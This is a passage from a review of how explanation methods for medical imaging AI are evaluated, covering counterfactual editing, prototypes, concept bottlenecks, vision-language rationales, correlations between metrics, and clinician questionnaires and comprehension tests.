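In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) instead require each image to be usable, make the requested change, alter no other finding and have no visible faults. Of 2,400 requests, 97.4% achieved the requested change and 93.5% met all four requirements, so about one image in 25 made the right change but failed in some other way. Their software protects the rest of the image partly by pasting the original pixels back outside a mask. This cut the average error in protected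 areas from 0.0190 to 0.0075, so a good preservation score may be due in large part to the pasting.

Two edited images can also look equally realistic even though only one still shows the same patient. Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026) tested three editing methods on cross-sectional scans of the retina in *When the Edit Changes the Patient*. Four clinically trained readers each judged 240 pairs of scans, deciding whether both scans in a pair showed the same eye. When the team tuned one common method only for realism and successful edits, readers judged that its images showed a different eye more often than the same eye. Tuning for identity as well reduced realism and edit success only slightly.

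A generator may produce nearly the same image for many patients. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) describes a model that did this. The usual scores did not detect the fault because each output had the requested attribute and was a normal distance from its original. Kelly and colleagues check for this fault by measuring how much the altered images differ from one another and comparing this with the differences among the originals. The competing generative network they tested failed the check because its outputs were far too alike.

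Researchers can run some checks without an expert. A request for no change should return the original image, and so should making a change and then reversing it. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) reports both checks, along with the realism of the images and the success of the edits. When the number of attributes edited together rose from two to four, the edits remained about as successful, but the error after reversing them grew from 0.055 to 0.069. If a change is a matter of degree, researchers can also measure how much of the requested change the software produces. In *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, one method produced 82% of the requested increase in ventricle size in brain scans, and another produced 47%.

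Many of these studies evaluate an image editor, not an explanation. Garcia and colleagues edited images to get extra training data and did not examine whether the edits changed a classifier's output. Afaq and Raza gave their software the name of a finding to add or remove. A perfect editor of this kind would show what a disease looks like rather than what a particular classifier relies on.

### Similar cases and prototypes

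Retrieval software usually finds similar cases by comparing a classifier's internal features for the new image with those for stored images. The simplest score is the share of retrieved cases with the right diagnosis. If three of five retrieved X-rays show a pneumothorax, the score is 0.6. This is a weak test of relevance, because a classifier that relied on chest tubes would score well by retrieving X-rays of other patients with tubes, most of whom have had a pneumothorax.

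Radiologists can rate the matches instead, but they need to know whether "similar" refers to the disease, its size, its position or the general look of the film. At least two should rate each pair independently, since an average rating means little if the raters disagree. Random cases with the same diagnosis make a useful control. If radiologists rate these as just as relevant as the software's matches, the software has added nothing beyond the diagnosis label.

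Good ratings show that a match is plausible, but the model may not depend on it. When software looks up similar cases after the classifier has finished, deleting the matched case would not change the output. To learn whether the case mattered during training, researchers would have to retrain the classifier without it, and removing one image among thousands rarely makes a measurable difference.

A prototype network builds the dependence in. It learns a set of typical image patches, scores how closely the new image matches each one, and adds up the results:

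y = Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ

Here sⱼ is the match with prototype j and wⱼ is that prototype's weight. A match of 0.8 with a weight of 2 adds 1.6 to the score for the disease, and removing the prototype lowers the score by exactly 1.6. The sum is faithful by construction, but it may still be unclear why the patches match. Two patches might match because both contain the edge of a collapsed lung or because both came from the same scanner, and the screen would show the same pair either way. Researchers can investigate by changing one property at a time, such as the contrast, and recalculating the match.

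### Concepts

Concept explanations can also be post hoc. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) shifts a classifier's internal features until the output changes from "no finding" to a disease, then lists the concepts that contributed most. The top concepts agreed with radiologists' views, which is again evidence of plausibility. The paper left a measure of faithfulness to future work.

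In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network predicts concepts such as "visible lung edge" from the image, and another part calculates the diagnosis from those predictions alone. Researchers first score each concept's predictions against experts' labels. Accuracy can mislead when a sign is rare, because a model that never reports a sign found in 2% of patients is right about that sign 98% of the time.

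They can then correct a concept by hand and see whether the diagnosis improves. Suppose a model calculates its pneumothorax score as 0.7 × "visible lung edge" + 0.3 × "no lung markings beyond it" and flags any score above 0.5. For one patient, it predicts 0.2 and 0.9, so the score is 0.41 and the model doesn't flag the image. A radiologist who can see the edge changes the 0.2 to 1, which raises the score to 0.97. Researchers plot diagnostic accuracy over a whole test set against the number of concepts corrected. The curve depends on the order of correction, so they should report whether they started with random concepts or with those that had the most uncertain predictions. *S-Chain* (2025) applies the same idea to written reasoning by supplying the correct image regions, then the correct intermediate steps, and measuring the effect on the final answer.

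Correction can fail because of leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about something other than that concept. A network might learn to give "visible lung edge" a score of 0.9 when there is also a chest tube and 0.7 when there isn't. Both scores mean "present" to a radiologist, but the second part of the network can use the difference to detect the tube. Setting the score to 1 by hand removes this information, so the diagnosis may get worse even though the score is now correct.

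One test for leakage is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 and see how much diagnostic accuracy falls. Some of the fall may not be due to leakage, since a score of 0.6 can simply reflect uncertainty about the concept. A more specific test is to take patients with identical expert labels for every concept and try to predict something outside the concept list, such as the tube, from their concept scores. If this works better than chance, the scores contain information beyond the listed concepts.

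### Written rationales: altering the image

A written report can be right about the patient and still be an unfaithful rationale. For example, a model might detect a pneumothorax from the chest tube but describe the lung edge. Another model might mistake a skin fold for the lung edge and report it as the lung edge, which would be a faithful rationale for a wrong diagnosis. Comparing the text with a radiologist's report can't show whether the rationale is faithful.

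The most direct way to test whether the text depends on the image is to remove the image. *CheXthought* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked several models to interpret a chest X-ray without supplying one. Every model reported abnormalities every time, though the request may have encouraged this by implying that an X-ray existed. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), models given a blank image and a question about a heart attack described detailed changes on a heart tracing.

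In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked four models to assign mammograms to standard categories (BI-RADS) for breast density and suspicion of cancer, and included "none of the above" as an option in every question. They then replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a blank image, or left it out. The table shows how often each model chose "none of the above", which was the right answer only when there was no valid mammogram.

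| Model | BI-RADS, real image | BI-RADS, no valid image | Density, real image | Density, no valid image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.7% |
| Lingshu | 0.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 62.8% | 91.7% | 33.2% | 81.5% |
| InternVL3 | 13.7% | 91.0% | 0.0% | 75.3% |

Qwen2-VL's 91.7% is less impressive because it also declined to classify most of the real mammograms. MedGemma gave a BI-RADS category every time, whether or not it was shown a breast. All four are small open models, and on BI-RADS none did better than always choosing the most common category. The rates may be quite different for the leading commercial systems.

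*Beyond Accuracy*, by Zafar, Murali and Vashist, tests models with real, blank and shuffled images. It measures how often a model makes claims about what it can see even though its answer stays the same whatever the image. Blank images give the clearer result, because an unchanged answer after shuffling may be correct if both patients have, say, normal lungs.

Nam and colleagues also compared each answer with the category that its rationale supported. The two usually agreed, but agreement can be superficial. For one mammogram, the reference answer was BI-RADS 0, meaning the patient needs further imaging. InternVL3 answered 0 and named that category in its rationale, but described the breast as normal, which would be BI-RADS 1. MedGemma also described the breast as normal and answered 1. InternVL3's answer was correct, but only MedGemma's followed from its description. Software that checks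 only which category the rationale names would miss InternVL3's contradiction.

### Written rationales: altering the stated reason

If the stated reasoning produced the answer, changing the reasoning should change the answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two medical models and about 500 short-answer questions each, mostly yes-or-no. Another language model edited one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as "enlarged" to "normal", and identified the answer the new text implied. The researchers then gave the edited text back to the medical model with the original image and counted how often its answer changed to the implied one.

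| How the model received the edited reasoning | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence, with an instruction to trust it | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Labelled "your own earlier finding", without that instruction | 16.0% | 45.9% |
| Inserted in place of the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |

Rewording the text without changing its meaning altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the effect came from the content. How the text was delivered mattered greatly for LLaVA-Med, whose reasoning seems to have little effect on its answers in one row and to largely determine them in another. Bhowal and colleagues consider the last row the stronger test, because the model receives the text as its own output and not as someone else's claim.

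However, a high score isn't clearly a good sign, because the test can't distinguish a model that reasons in writing from one that accepts whatever text it receives. Whenever the original reasoning was right, the image contradicted the edited text, and a careful reader would have noticed. When the edited text was presented as evidence, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 47.6%. Both models followed the text more often when a grey square replaced the image, so the image did reduce their reliance on the text a little.

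The test also shows only that the written reasoning can change the answer, not that it produced the original answer. The reasoning was often unnecessary, since LLaVA-Med gave the same answer from the image alone as it did with its own reasoning on 90% of the test questions, and MedGemma did so on 82%.

Changes between left and right often failed to carry through to the answer, a clinically important weakness that the averages hide. When the edited reasoning was inserted directly, changes to whether a finding was present carried through 86% of the time for LLaVA-Med and 74% for MedGemma. Changes between left and right did so 17% and 47% of the time, though these figures come from only 29 and 38 questions. No clinician checked the implied answers.

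Bhowal and colleagues also describe an earlier approach by Moll and colleagues (2025), who added a cue to the input, such as a fake radiologist's opinion or a leaked answer, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. If a model uses the fake opinion but explains its answer by the shape of the heart, its rationale is unfaithful, even if the heart is enlarged. Text cues shifted the explanations more than image cues did.

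### Checking each statement

Software can also check a report sentence by sentence. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) uses RadFact, an evaluation method that first checks whether the reference report supports a sentence and then whether the region marked for that sentence is correct. If a sentence placed a nodule in the correct lung but its box was on the other lung, it would pass the first check and fail the second.

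Li, Ni and Li (2026), in *EviGround-CT*, start from reports without regions. A separate network reads each sentence about an abnormality on a chest CT scan and marks where the evidence should be. The sentence counts as supported if experts marked the same kind of abnormality there, with an IoU of at least 0.10 or a centre within 30 mm. The score is

evidence-supported precision = supported findings / all findings checked

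Of 137 findings, 36 (0.263) had support when the network received only the type of abnormality, and 50 (0.365) had support when it received the full sentence. The reports were the same both times, so the score depends heavily on the checker. The remaining 87 findings are not necessarily false, because the experts had not marked every abnormality. Li and colleagues warn against treating the unsupported share as a rate of invented findings.

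These checks test whether a report's statements are correct, not how the report generator arrived at them, because the network that marks the region receives only the scan and the finished sentence. They also tend to miss findings that the report leaves out. A report that mentions one obvious finding and omits a cancer could get a perfect precision score. *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (2025) leaves detecting omissions to future work.

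Software that checks AI statements also needs testing. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) studied software that compares a statement with both the patient's report and a cited passage from a reference work. The usual way to test such software is to replace or remove the passage and measure whether performance drops. A simple word-based program passed this test without ever seeing the patient's report. General language models accepted 83% of statements that agreed with the report but were not supported by the cited passage. Models trained on examples in which either the report or the passage could fail to support the statement accepted 17%.

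### Comparing one form with another

None of these scores applies to every form of explanation. A deletion curve needs a ranking of pixels, which a written rationale doesn't have, and a heatmap includes no altered image to test for a change in the model's output. Researchers can convert one form into another, for instance by subtracting a counterfactual from the original image to map the differences. But the map no longer shows what the changed area turned into, which was the purpose of the counterfactual. Reducing a sentence to its marked image region similarly discards what the sentence claims.

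Scores for different forms of explanation would not be comparable even if they were on the same scale. An 85% success rate for counterfactuals and an evidence-supported precision of 0.365 for reports measure different things, and neither is a basis for choosing which form of explanation a radiologist should have.

Every form of explanation has a user with a task, so forms can be compared by asking users the same question about each, even though their computed scores are not comparable. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* compared counterfactuals with heatmaps this way. Two radiologists saw 240 predictions from one classifier and rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that each prediction was correct. Such a comparison has to include wrong predictions, because greater confidence counts in favour of an explanation only when the prediction is right. Ud Din,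 Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with clinicians and found tentative signs that the form matters, with examples and concepts linked to better decisions more clearly than heatmaps were.

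## Whether computed scores agree with one another and with clinical judgement

A proxy metric is worth using only if it ranks explanations in roughly the same order as the property it stands for. Researchers can check whether metrics for the same property agree with one another and with an outside standard, such as radiologists' judgement.

### How researchers validate a metric

Both checks usually end in a correlation. Researchers score several explanation methods, rank them by each metric and calculate Spearman's rank correlation. With n methods and no ties,

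ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. If a metric ranks five methods 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and radiologists rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. That sounds convincing, but with so few methods a high correlation can easily arise by chance. Even with eight methods, ρ has to reach about 0.74 to pass the usual 5% test of significance.

A low correlation can also be misleading, because a metric whose rankings change from one batch of images to the next can't agree closely with any other measure. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) proposes checking the reliability of heatmap metrics with ideas from psychological testing. By a standard result in that field, random error limits the correlation between two measures to √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities (how strongly each correlates with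 a repeat of itself). With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the correlation can't be expected to exceed 0.63, however closely the underlying properties match.

Pooling results from different networks can also make a metric appear to agree with radiologists when it ranks the methods in the wrong order within each network. Suppose three methods score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a metric with one network, and their agreement with radiologists is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. With a second network, they score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and their agreement is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The rank correlation (ρ) is −1 within each network but 0.54 across all six results, because the first network has higher values on both measures.

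A developer choosing an explanation method for one network should look at correlations computed within a single network. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which is not about medical images, reports that correlations between its metric and established ones changed when the comparison was restricted to a single dataset and model.

Even reliable metrics may disagree because they define a property differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes faithfulness as an incompletely specified relation between model and explanation, and rewrites eight measures of it in a common form. One of them, infidelity, treats the heatmap as a prediction of how the output will change when noise alters the image:

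infidelity = average of (e·g − [f(x) − f(x − e)])²

Here e is the noise, g is the heatmap, e·g is the predicted change and f is the model's output. Another measure, faithfulness correlation, replaces sets of pixels and correlates the resulting changes in output with the sums of the heatmap's values over those sets. Doubling every value in a heatmap leaves the faithfulness correlation the same but usually changes the infidelity. Neither measure is wrong. They respond differently because only infidelity requires the heatmap to predict the size of the change.

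*DocXEval* (2026), which tested models that read documents, found strong correlations among several faithfulness metrics, but infidelity correlated with none of the others. Infidelity also did not statistically distinguish the explanation methods, so its lack of agreement may be due to unreliability as much as to its definition. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) concluded that different metrics seem to measure different properties of heatmaps, and that results on one dataset don't necessarily apply to another.

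### Eleven methods, three networks and six metrics

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues extended this kind of comparison to medical images in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 workshop paper. They tested 11 heatmap methods on three networks, using ImageNet photographs and ten datasets from MedMNIST, a standardised collection of small medical images. The ten datasets cover CT, eye scans, microscopy, skin photographs and breast ultrasound. The networks were ResNet-50, which is convolutional; ViT-Base, a vision transformer; and CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with text.

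The team measured faithfulness with insertion, deletion and infidelity. For localisation, they used two scores, PIC and AIC, which track the model's confidence and accuracy as highlighted regions are restored to a blurred image. For robustness, they used sensitivity, the largest change in a heatmap when a little noise is added to the image. They ranked the methods on each of the six metrics and averaged the ranks.

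SmoothGrad was the best method overall for ResNet-50, Grad-CAM for ViT-Base and occlusion for CLIP. SmoothGrad ranked second from last on ViT-Base. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best average rank on photographs (2.67) and the worst on CT images (7.78). Kowsar and colleagues conclude that developers should test a method on their own network and type of image before choosing it.

They also conclude that the three groups of metrics rate methods differently. They give no correlation coefficients, but their supplement contains enough scores to calculate some. The table shows how closely the ranking by insertion matches the rankings by three other metrics. With 11 methods, a correlation needs to be about 0.62 to be significant.

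| Insertion compared with | ResNet-50, photographs | ViT-Base, photographs | CLIP, photographs | ResNet-50, CT (OrganAMNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIC ("localisation") | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Deletion | −0.15 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Sensitivity | −0.11 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.54 |

On photographs, insertion agrees better with PIC, which is in the localisation group, than with deletion, which is in the same group as insertion. This makes sense because PIC, like insertion, restores an image in the order given by the heatmap. PIC doesn't use an expert's outline, so it can't show whether a heatmap is on the lesion. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence on whether overlap with radiologists' annotations is associated with faithfulness.

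The disagreement between insertion and deletion is more surprising. With ResNet-50 on photographs, Grad-CAM was the best of the 11 methods on insertion and the worst on deletion. Grad-CAM highlights broad regions, so insertion quickly restores a recognisable object. Methods with scattered highlights may have an unfair advantage on deletion, because removing scattered patches can confuse a classifier wherever they are.

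Several details make the exact rankings doubtful:

- The supplement gives identical PIC and AIC scores for each method in its ImageNet and ResNet-50 tables, although one tracks confidence and the other accuracy. The average rank therefore counts the same result twice.
- On two of the medical datasets, TissueMNIST and RetinaMNIST, PIC with ResNet-50 is 0.500 for every method, so it can't separate them. The team notes that the network put almost every image in one class there and that PIC and AIC fail. On five other datasets, PIC still varies between methods, but Grad-CAM and occlusion both score 0.500 with almost no variation between images.
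- With ResNet-50 on photographs, occlusion has a sensitivity of exactly zero, which Kowsar and colleagues attribute to its deterministic sliding window. But plain gradients are deterministic too, and their sensitivity is 0.477. On one of the CT datasets, occlusion's own sensitivity is 0.898.
- The supplement and the main table sometimes name different winners. For ResNet-50 on ultrasound, plain gradients win in the main table and occlusion wins in the supplement.

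Infidelity barely distinguished the methods here either. With ResNet-50 on photographs, it ranged only from 0.075 to 0.090. Kowsar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that methods differ mainly in robustness. However, they rescaled every heatmap to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. Infidelity depends on the heatmap's scale, so the rescaling may have removed real differences.

The difference in rankings between ViT-Base and CLIP could come from the models' design as well as their training. The paper treats the two as the same transformer with different training, but the supplement lists a version of ViT-Base with smaller image patches for photographs and a different network, MedViT, for medical images.

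The benchmark supports the general warning against trusting one metric or one network, but its guide to choosing a method needs confirmation. It provides little evidence about radiology, because the team excluded both chest X-ray datasets and the networks identified organs, not diseases, in the CT tasks. The team also scored heatmaps only for images that the networks classified correctly.

### Improving localisation without improving faithfulness

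If two scores measure the same thing, raising one should raise the other. Testing this is more direct than comparing existing methods. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) applied the test to brain tumours in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*.

The researchers used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, on which radiologists had outlined each tumour. They trained two versions of a ResNet-50 to classify tumours as meningioma, glioma or pituitary. One was trained normally. The other had an added penalty when the Grad-CAM heatmap for a flipped or cropped image differed from the original heatmap flipped or cropped in the same way. Neither version was trained on the tumour outlines. The researchers repeated the comparison five times, holding out different patients for testing each time.

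| Measure | Normal training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Hit rate | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the heatmap inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores rose for all three tumour types. Of the three faithfulness scores, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure localisation, faithfulness and consistency separately, and should not present a gain in one as a gain in another.

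The faithfulness results suggest no clear change more than they suggest a conflict between metrics. Insertion and deletion each changed by 0.05, less than their standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.07 across the five repeats. Results for single tumour types varied more. For meningiomas, deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41, while insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90.

With normal training, the network classified about 95% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the heatmap's strongest point fell on the tumour in only 7%. Pituitary tumours still had the best deletion score of the three types (0.07), though they also had the worst insertion score (0.43). Perhaps the network rarely predicts "pituitary" when part of the image is missing, regardless of which part. A random-order baseline could have tested this, but the study does not include one.

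The heatmaps may also have missed the tumour because the classifier did not rely on it. Earlier work on the same dataset showed that a classifier can predict the tumour type from other information, such as which slice of the brain someone chose to include. Akter and colleagues acknowledge this and several other limits. They tested one dataset, one network, one explanation method and one random seed, and they never measured the consistency that the penalty was meant to improve. A single case can show that better localisation does not always bring better faithfulness, but not how often it fails to.

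### Comparing scores with clinical evidence

Metrics that agree with one another could share the same fault, so comparing them with clinicians' judgement gives a separate check. In a small pilot for *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), two radiologists with three and four years of experience rated heatmaps on a five-point scale. The IoU of the heatmaps correlated with their ratings at 0.43 and 0.46. A contrast score, which compares the heatmap's values inside and outside the annotated region without a threshold, correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.54 and 0.60.

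Overlap scores thus capture only part of what radiologists mean by a good heatmap. A correlation of 0.46 means that differences in one ranking account for about a fifth of the differences in the other. Overlap scores and ratings both measure plausibility, so even a perfect correlation would not have shown that the heatmaps were faithful.

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026), published in *Medical Image Analysis* in June, made a much broader comparison. It covers seven metrics and eight explanation methods, with several network architectures and two tasks. The structural brain MRI scans came from UK Biobank and from ADNI, a large study of Alzheimer's disease. The researchers compared the metrics with three kinds of clinical evidence:

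- Voxel-based morphometry aligns many people's scans to a common template and tests, point by point, where the amount of brain tissue varies with a condition or trait.
- Regional volumetric associations do the same for whole structures, for instance by testing whether the volume of the hippocampus is related to a diagnosis.
- Expert assessments record radiologists' judgements of the explanations.

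Many commonly used metrics barely correlated with this evidence. Network architecture also significantly affected many of the metrics, so a high score could come from the network instead of the explanation method, as in the invented pooling example above. Only one metric, which the researchers call Robustness, did well throughout. It measures how stable explanations are across random training initialisations. Robustness agreed strongly with all three kinds of evidence, separated the quality of the method from the effect of the architecture, and required reasonably little computation. The researchers recommend it as a scalable proxy for clinical validity.

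This differs from the robustness in the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues, who kept the network fixed and added noise to the image. A method could do well on one and badly on the other. There is little published evidence on either. In the review by Munroe and colleagues, 62 of 75 neuroimaging studies did not evaluate the robustness of their explanations. The others mostly varied the training data, scan preparation or model settings. They examined average heatmaps for a population, which can be stable even if the heatmap for each patient is not.

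### Whether stability can serve as a proxy

Agreement with three different standards makes it unlikely that the June result is a fluke. There is also a simple reason to expect it. Suppose each training run produces a heatmap that consists of a shared pattern plus random noise, and let r be the correlation between the heatmaps from two runs. If c is the correlation between the shared pattern and the clinical evidence, then

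correlation of one heatmap with the clinical evidence = c × √r

If a method's stability, r, is 0.25, its agreement with anatomy can't exceed 0.5, because half the match is lost to noise. If r is 0.81, the limit is 0.9. Noisy methods will therefore tend to agree poorly with anatomy, so comparing eight methods with different noise levels could produce a strong correlation between stability and clinical agreement.

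But the formula sets only an upper limit. A method with r = 0.81 and c = 0 produces stable heatmaps that are unrelated to the disease. Low stability is therefore a better reason to reject a method than high stability is to accept one. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) similarly argues that the robustness of a single explanation method is not enough for trust.

A method can give the most repeatable heatmaps in one study and still do badly in another where researchers know the correct answer. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) describes a comparison of four methods on brain MRI in Alzheimer's disease, in which LRP gave the most repeatable heatmaps across training runs. In the known-answer tests by Siegel and colleagues, LRP often highlighted areas far from the target. The two studies used different tasks and versions of LRP, and some of those highlights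 may have been correct, so the results don't prove that the same heatmaps were both stable and wrong.

XRAI is a better test of the June conclusion because Arun and colleagues measured everything on the same chest X-rays. It scored highest of their eight methods on both repeatability and overlap with the radiologists' annotations, so stability accompanied clinical plausibility, as in the brain study. But XRAI failed the randomisation test, so a developer who chose it for its stability would have got the best overlap with the radiologists without good evidence that the heatmaps explained the classifier.

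The three standards in the June study can't rule this out because none of them measures faithfulness. Morphometry shows where brains differ across a population, but a network may need only one of those regions to produce its output. If the network relied on the hippocampus alone, a faithful heatmap would leave out the other affected regions and agree less well with morphometry. A deletion score that correlates poorly with anatomy may therefore still be a good measure of faithfulness. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* warns more generally that validating explanations against hypotheses and earlier findings is prone to bias.

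Population evidence also provides little information about an individual patient. A method that showed the same morphometry map for every patient would match that map perfectly and be perfectly stable. Comparing the heatmaps with something that varies between patients, such as the location of a lesion, would detect such a method.

Instability in explanations can come from differences between the trained models rather than from the explanation method. *A multi-seed analysis for brain age estimation* notes that different initialisations may lead to different models. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed trained the same architecture several times on chest X-rays, varying settings that should not have affected the task, and found that the explanations could change significantly. Some of those changes may have been correct, because the networks may have learned different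 cues. Researchers could check this by covering a cue, such as a chest tube, and comparing how much each network's output falls.

Arends, in *Signal or noise?*, also found that explanations for heart tracings varied widely between initialisations, tasks and methods. Arends concludes that they are unsuitable for critical uses such as healthcare and should be treated as exploratory at most. For a clinician, this is reasonable even if some of the variation accurately reflects differences between the networks. A hospital uses one trained network, and if retraining it would give a different reason for the same diagnosis, the reason is a poor guide to the disease.

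The brain results may not carry over to other kinds of image. Software can align healthy and diseased brains to one template, and conditions such as Alzheimer's disease tend to affect the same structures in different people. A lung nodule can be almost anywhere in the lungs, so there is no equivalent population map for comparison. A hospital would also find it hard to check a finished product's stability across training runs, because that test, like ROAR, requires retraining the model.

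A heatmap that agrees with anatomy is not necessarily useful. Radiologists already know that the hippocampus shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, so a heatmap that highlights it may not help them decide whether a particular patient has the disease. The June study compared metrics with anatomy and expert opinion, not with the accuracy of radiologists' decisions, so stability is at best a proxy for clinical plausibility.

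## Clinicians' ratings and tests of their understanding

Stability and the other computed scores are meant to predict what clinicians will think of an explanation. Researchers can also ask the clinicians directly, usually with a questionnaire that takes a few minutes. Less often, they test whether the clinicians have understood the explanation, which differs from asking whether they feel they have.

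### Questionnaires and how to score them

Most questionnaires use Likert items, which are statements that people rate from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). For example, *Evaluating Uncertainty-Based Deep Learning Explanations for Prostate Lesion Detection* (Trombley, Gulum and colleagues, 2022) asked radiologists to rate the statement "This visualization adequately justifies the classification". Researchers usually report the average rating, which can hide disagreement. If half the radiologists choose 1 and the other half choose 5, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had chosen 3.

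Many teams write their own items, but standard scales also exist. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman and colleagues published in 2018, has eight items on a five-point scale. People rate, for instance, whether the explanation is detailed enough and whether it helps them judge when to trust the software. Researchers usually average the eight answers. Hoffman and colleagues checked their choice of items mainly with other researchers, not with clinicians.

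Holzinger, Carrington and Müller published the System Causability Scale in 2020 with medicine in mind. Its ten items cover matters such as whether people understood the explanations without help and could relate them to what they already knew. The score is the sum of the ratings divided by the highest possible total:

score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀) / 50

Answering 3 to every item gives a score of 0.6, so 0.6 indicates indifference rather than mild approval. The developers illustrated the scale with one physician's ratings of a heart-risk calculator, which shows how to use the scale but doesn't validate it.

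Trust-in-automation scales are older and come from outside medicine. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known one in 2000, with twelve items drawn from studies of university students. Users rate each item from 1 to 7. Some items express trust (the system is dependable) and others distrust (the user is wary of it). Researchers subtract each distrust rating from 8, so that a high number always means trust, and then average all twelve.

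Validation often begins with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items of a scale go together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σ_T²)

Here k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item i, and σ_T² is the variance of people's total scores. If eight items each have a variance of 1 and the total scores have a variance of 32, α is 0.86, which most researchers would call good. But eight statements about how attractive a heatmap looks could also reach 0.86. To find out whether a scale measures understanding, researchers have to compare it with something outside the questionnaire, such as a comprehension test taken by the clinicians who will use the software.

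Clinicians can also rank several explanations of the same image. Ranking stops a generous rater from giving everything a 5, but one explanation always comes first, even if the clinicians consider them all useless.

The choice of raters can matter more than the choice of scale. In *Explainable neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence for automated interpretation of corneal topography*, two senior specialists rated 20 AI-written reports on patients' corneas for clarity, traceability of the reasoning and clinical usefulness, with average ratings of 4.7 to 4.8 out of 5. The specialists agreed closely, but they had also set the project's reference diagnoses, and clinicians with no part in the work might have given lower ratings.

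### Testing what clinicians have understood

A comprehension test has right and wrong answers. The simplest questions are about the display, such as whether red on a heatmap means severe disease or a strong influence on the output. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests harder tasks, including analysis of annotated images and written explanations. In this proposal, a competent clinician can interpret a heatmap alongside the radiology report and name a limitation of the method that produced the heatmap.

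Another test is to hide the model's output, show the clinician the image and the explanation, and ask what the model concluded. Clinicians can score well on this test without understanding the model. Suppose a classifier and a radiologist each get 90% of X-rays right and make independent errors. A radiologist who ignores the heatmap and gives their own diagnosis will match the classifier on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the X-rays. If researchers pick X-rays so that the classifier is wrong on half of them, the radiologist would match it only 50% of the time. Researchers should also ask for predictions without the explanation and count only the improvement when it is shown.

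Even if clinicians get better at predicting the classifier's output, they may not understand much about how it works. If heatmaps appear only for positive results, anyone can predict the output by checking for colour. Researchers can learn more by asking what would change the output. For an X-ray with a chest tube, they could ask whether the classifier would still report a pneumothorax without the tube, then edit out the tube and run the classifier again. This tests whether clinicians understand how the classifier works and not only what it concluded, although the edit itself can disturb the classifier, as in deletion tests.

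Clinicians may not realise that they have misunderstood an AI's output. A review by Ud Din and colleagues describes a study of 27 ophthalmologists in which self-assessed understanding often exceeded actual comprehension, which varied across six types of AI output. In that study, *Translating the machine* (Wysocki, Mak and colleagues, 2025), a single investigator interviewed 10 ophthalmic specialists, 10 ophthalmic practitioners and 7 oncologists about AI analyses of retinal scans, intended to detect eye damage from cancer drugs. The study's abstract describes Likert questions about understanding, trust and readiness to use AI, but doesn't mention a gap between rated and tested understanding. The only source here for the overestimate is therefore the review, which doesn't say how large it was.

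The gap between how well clinicians rate their understanding and how well they do on a test is hard to measure, because a rating of 4 out of 5 and a test score of 60% are not on the same scale. Researchers can instead ask clinicians how many test questions they think they answered correctly. A clinician who expects 8 out of 10 and gets 5 has overestimated their understanding.

### Two kinds of explanation for prostate MRI

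Prostate MRI is one of the few areas where researchers have asked radiologists about different kinds of explanation for much the same task. Ud Din and colleagues write that radiologists in one study rated heatmaps poorly on every dimension and that another study reported good results for concept-based explanations, but the contrast in the original papers is weaker.

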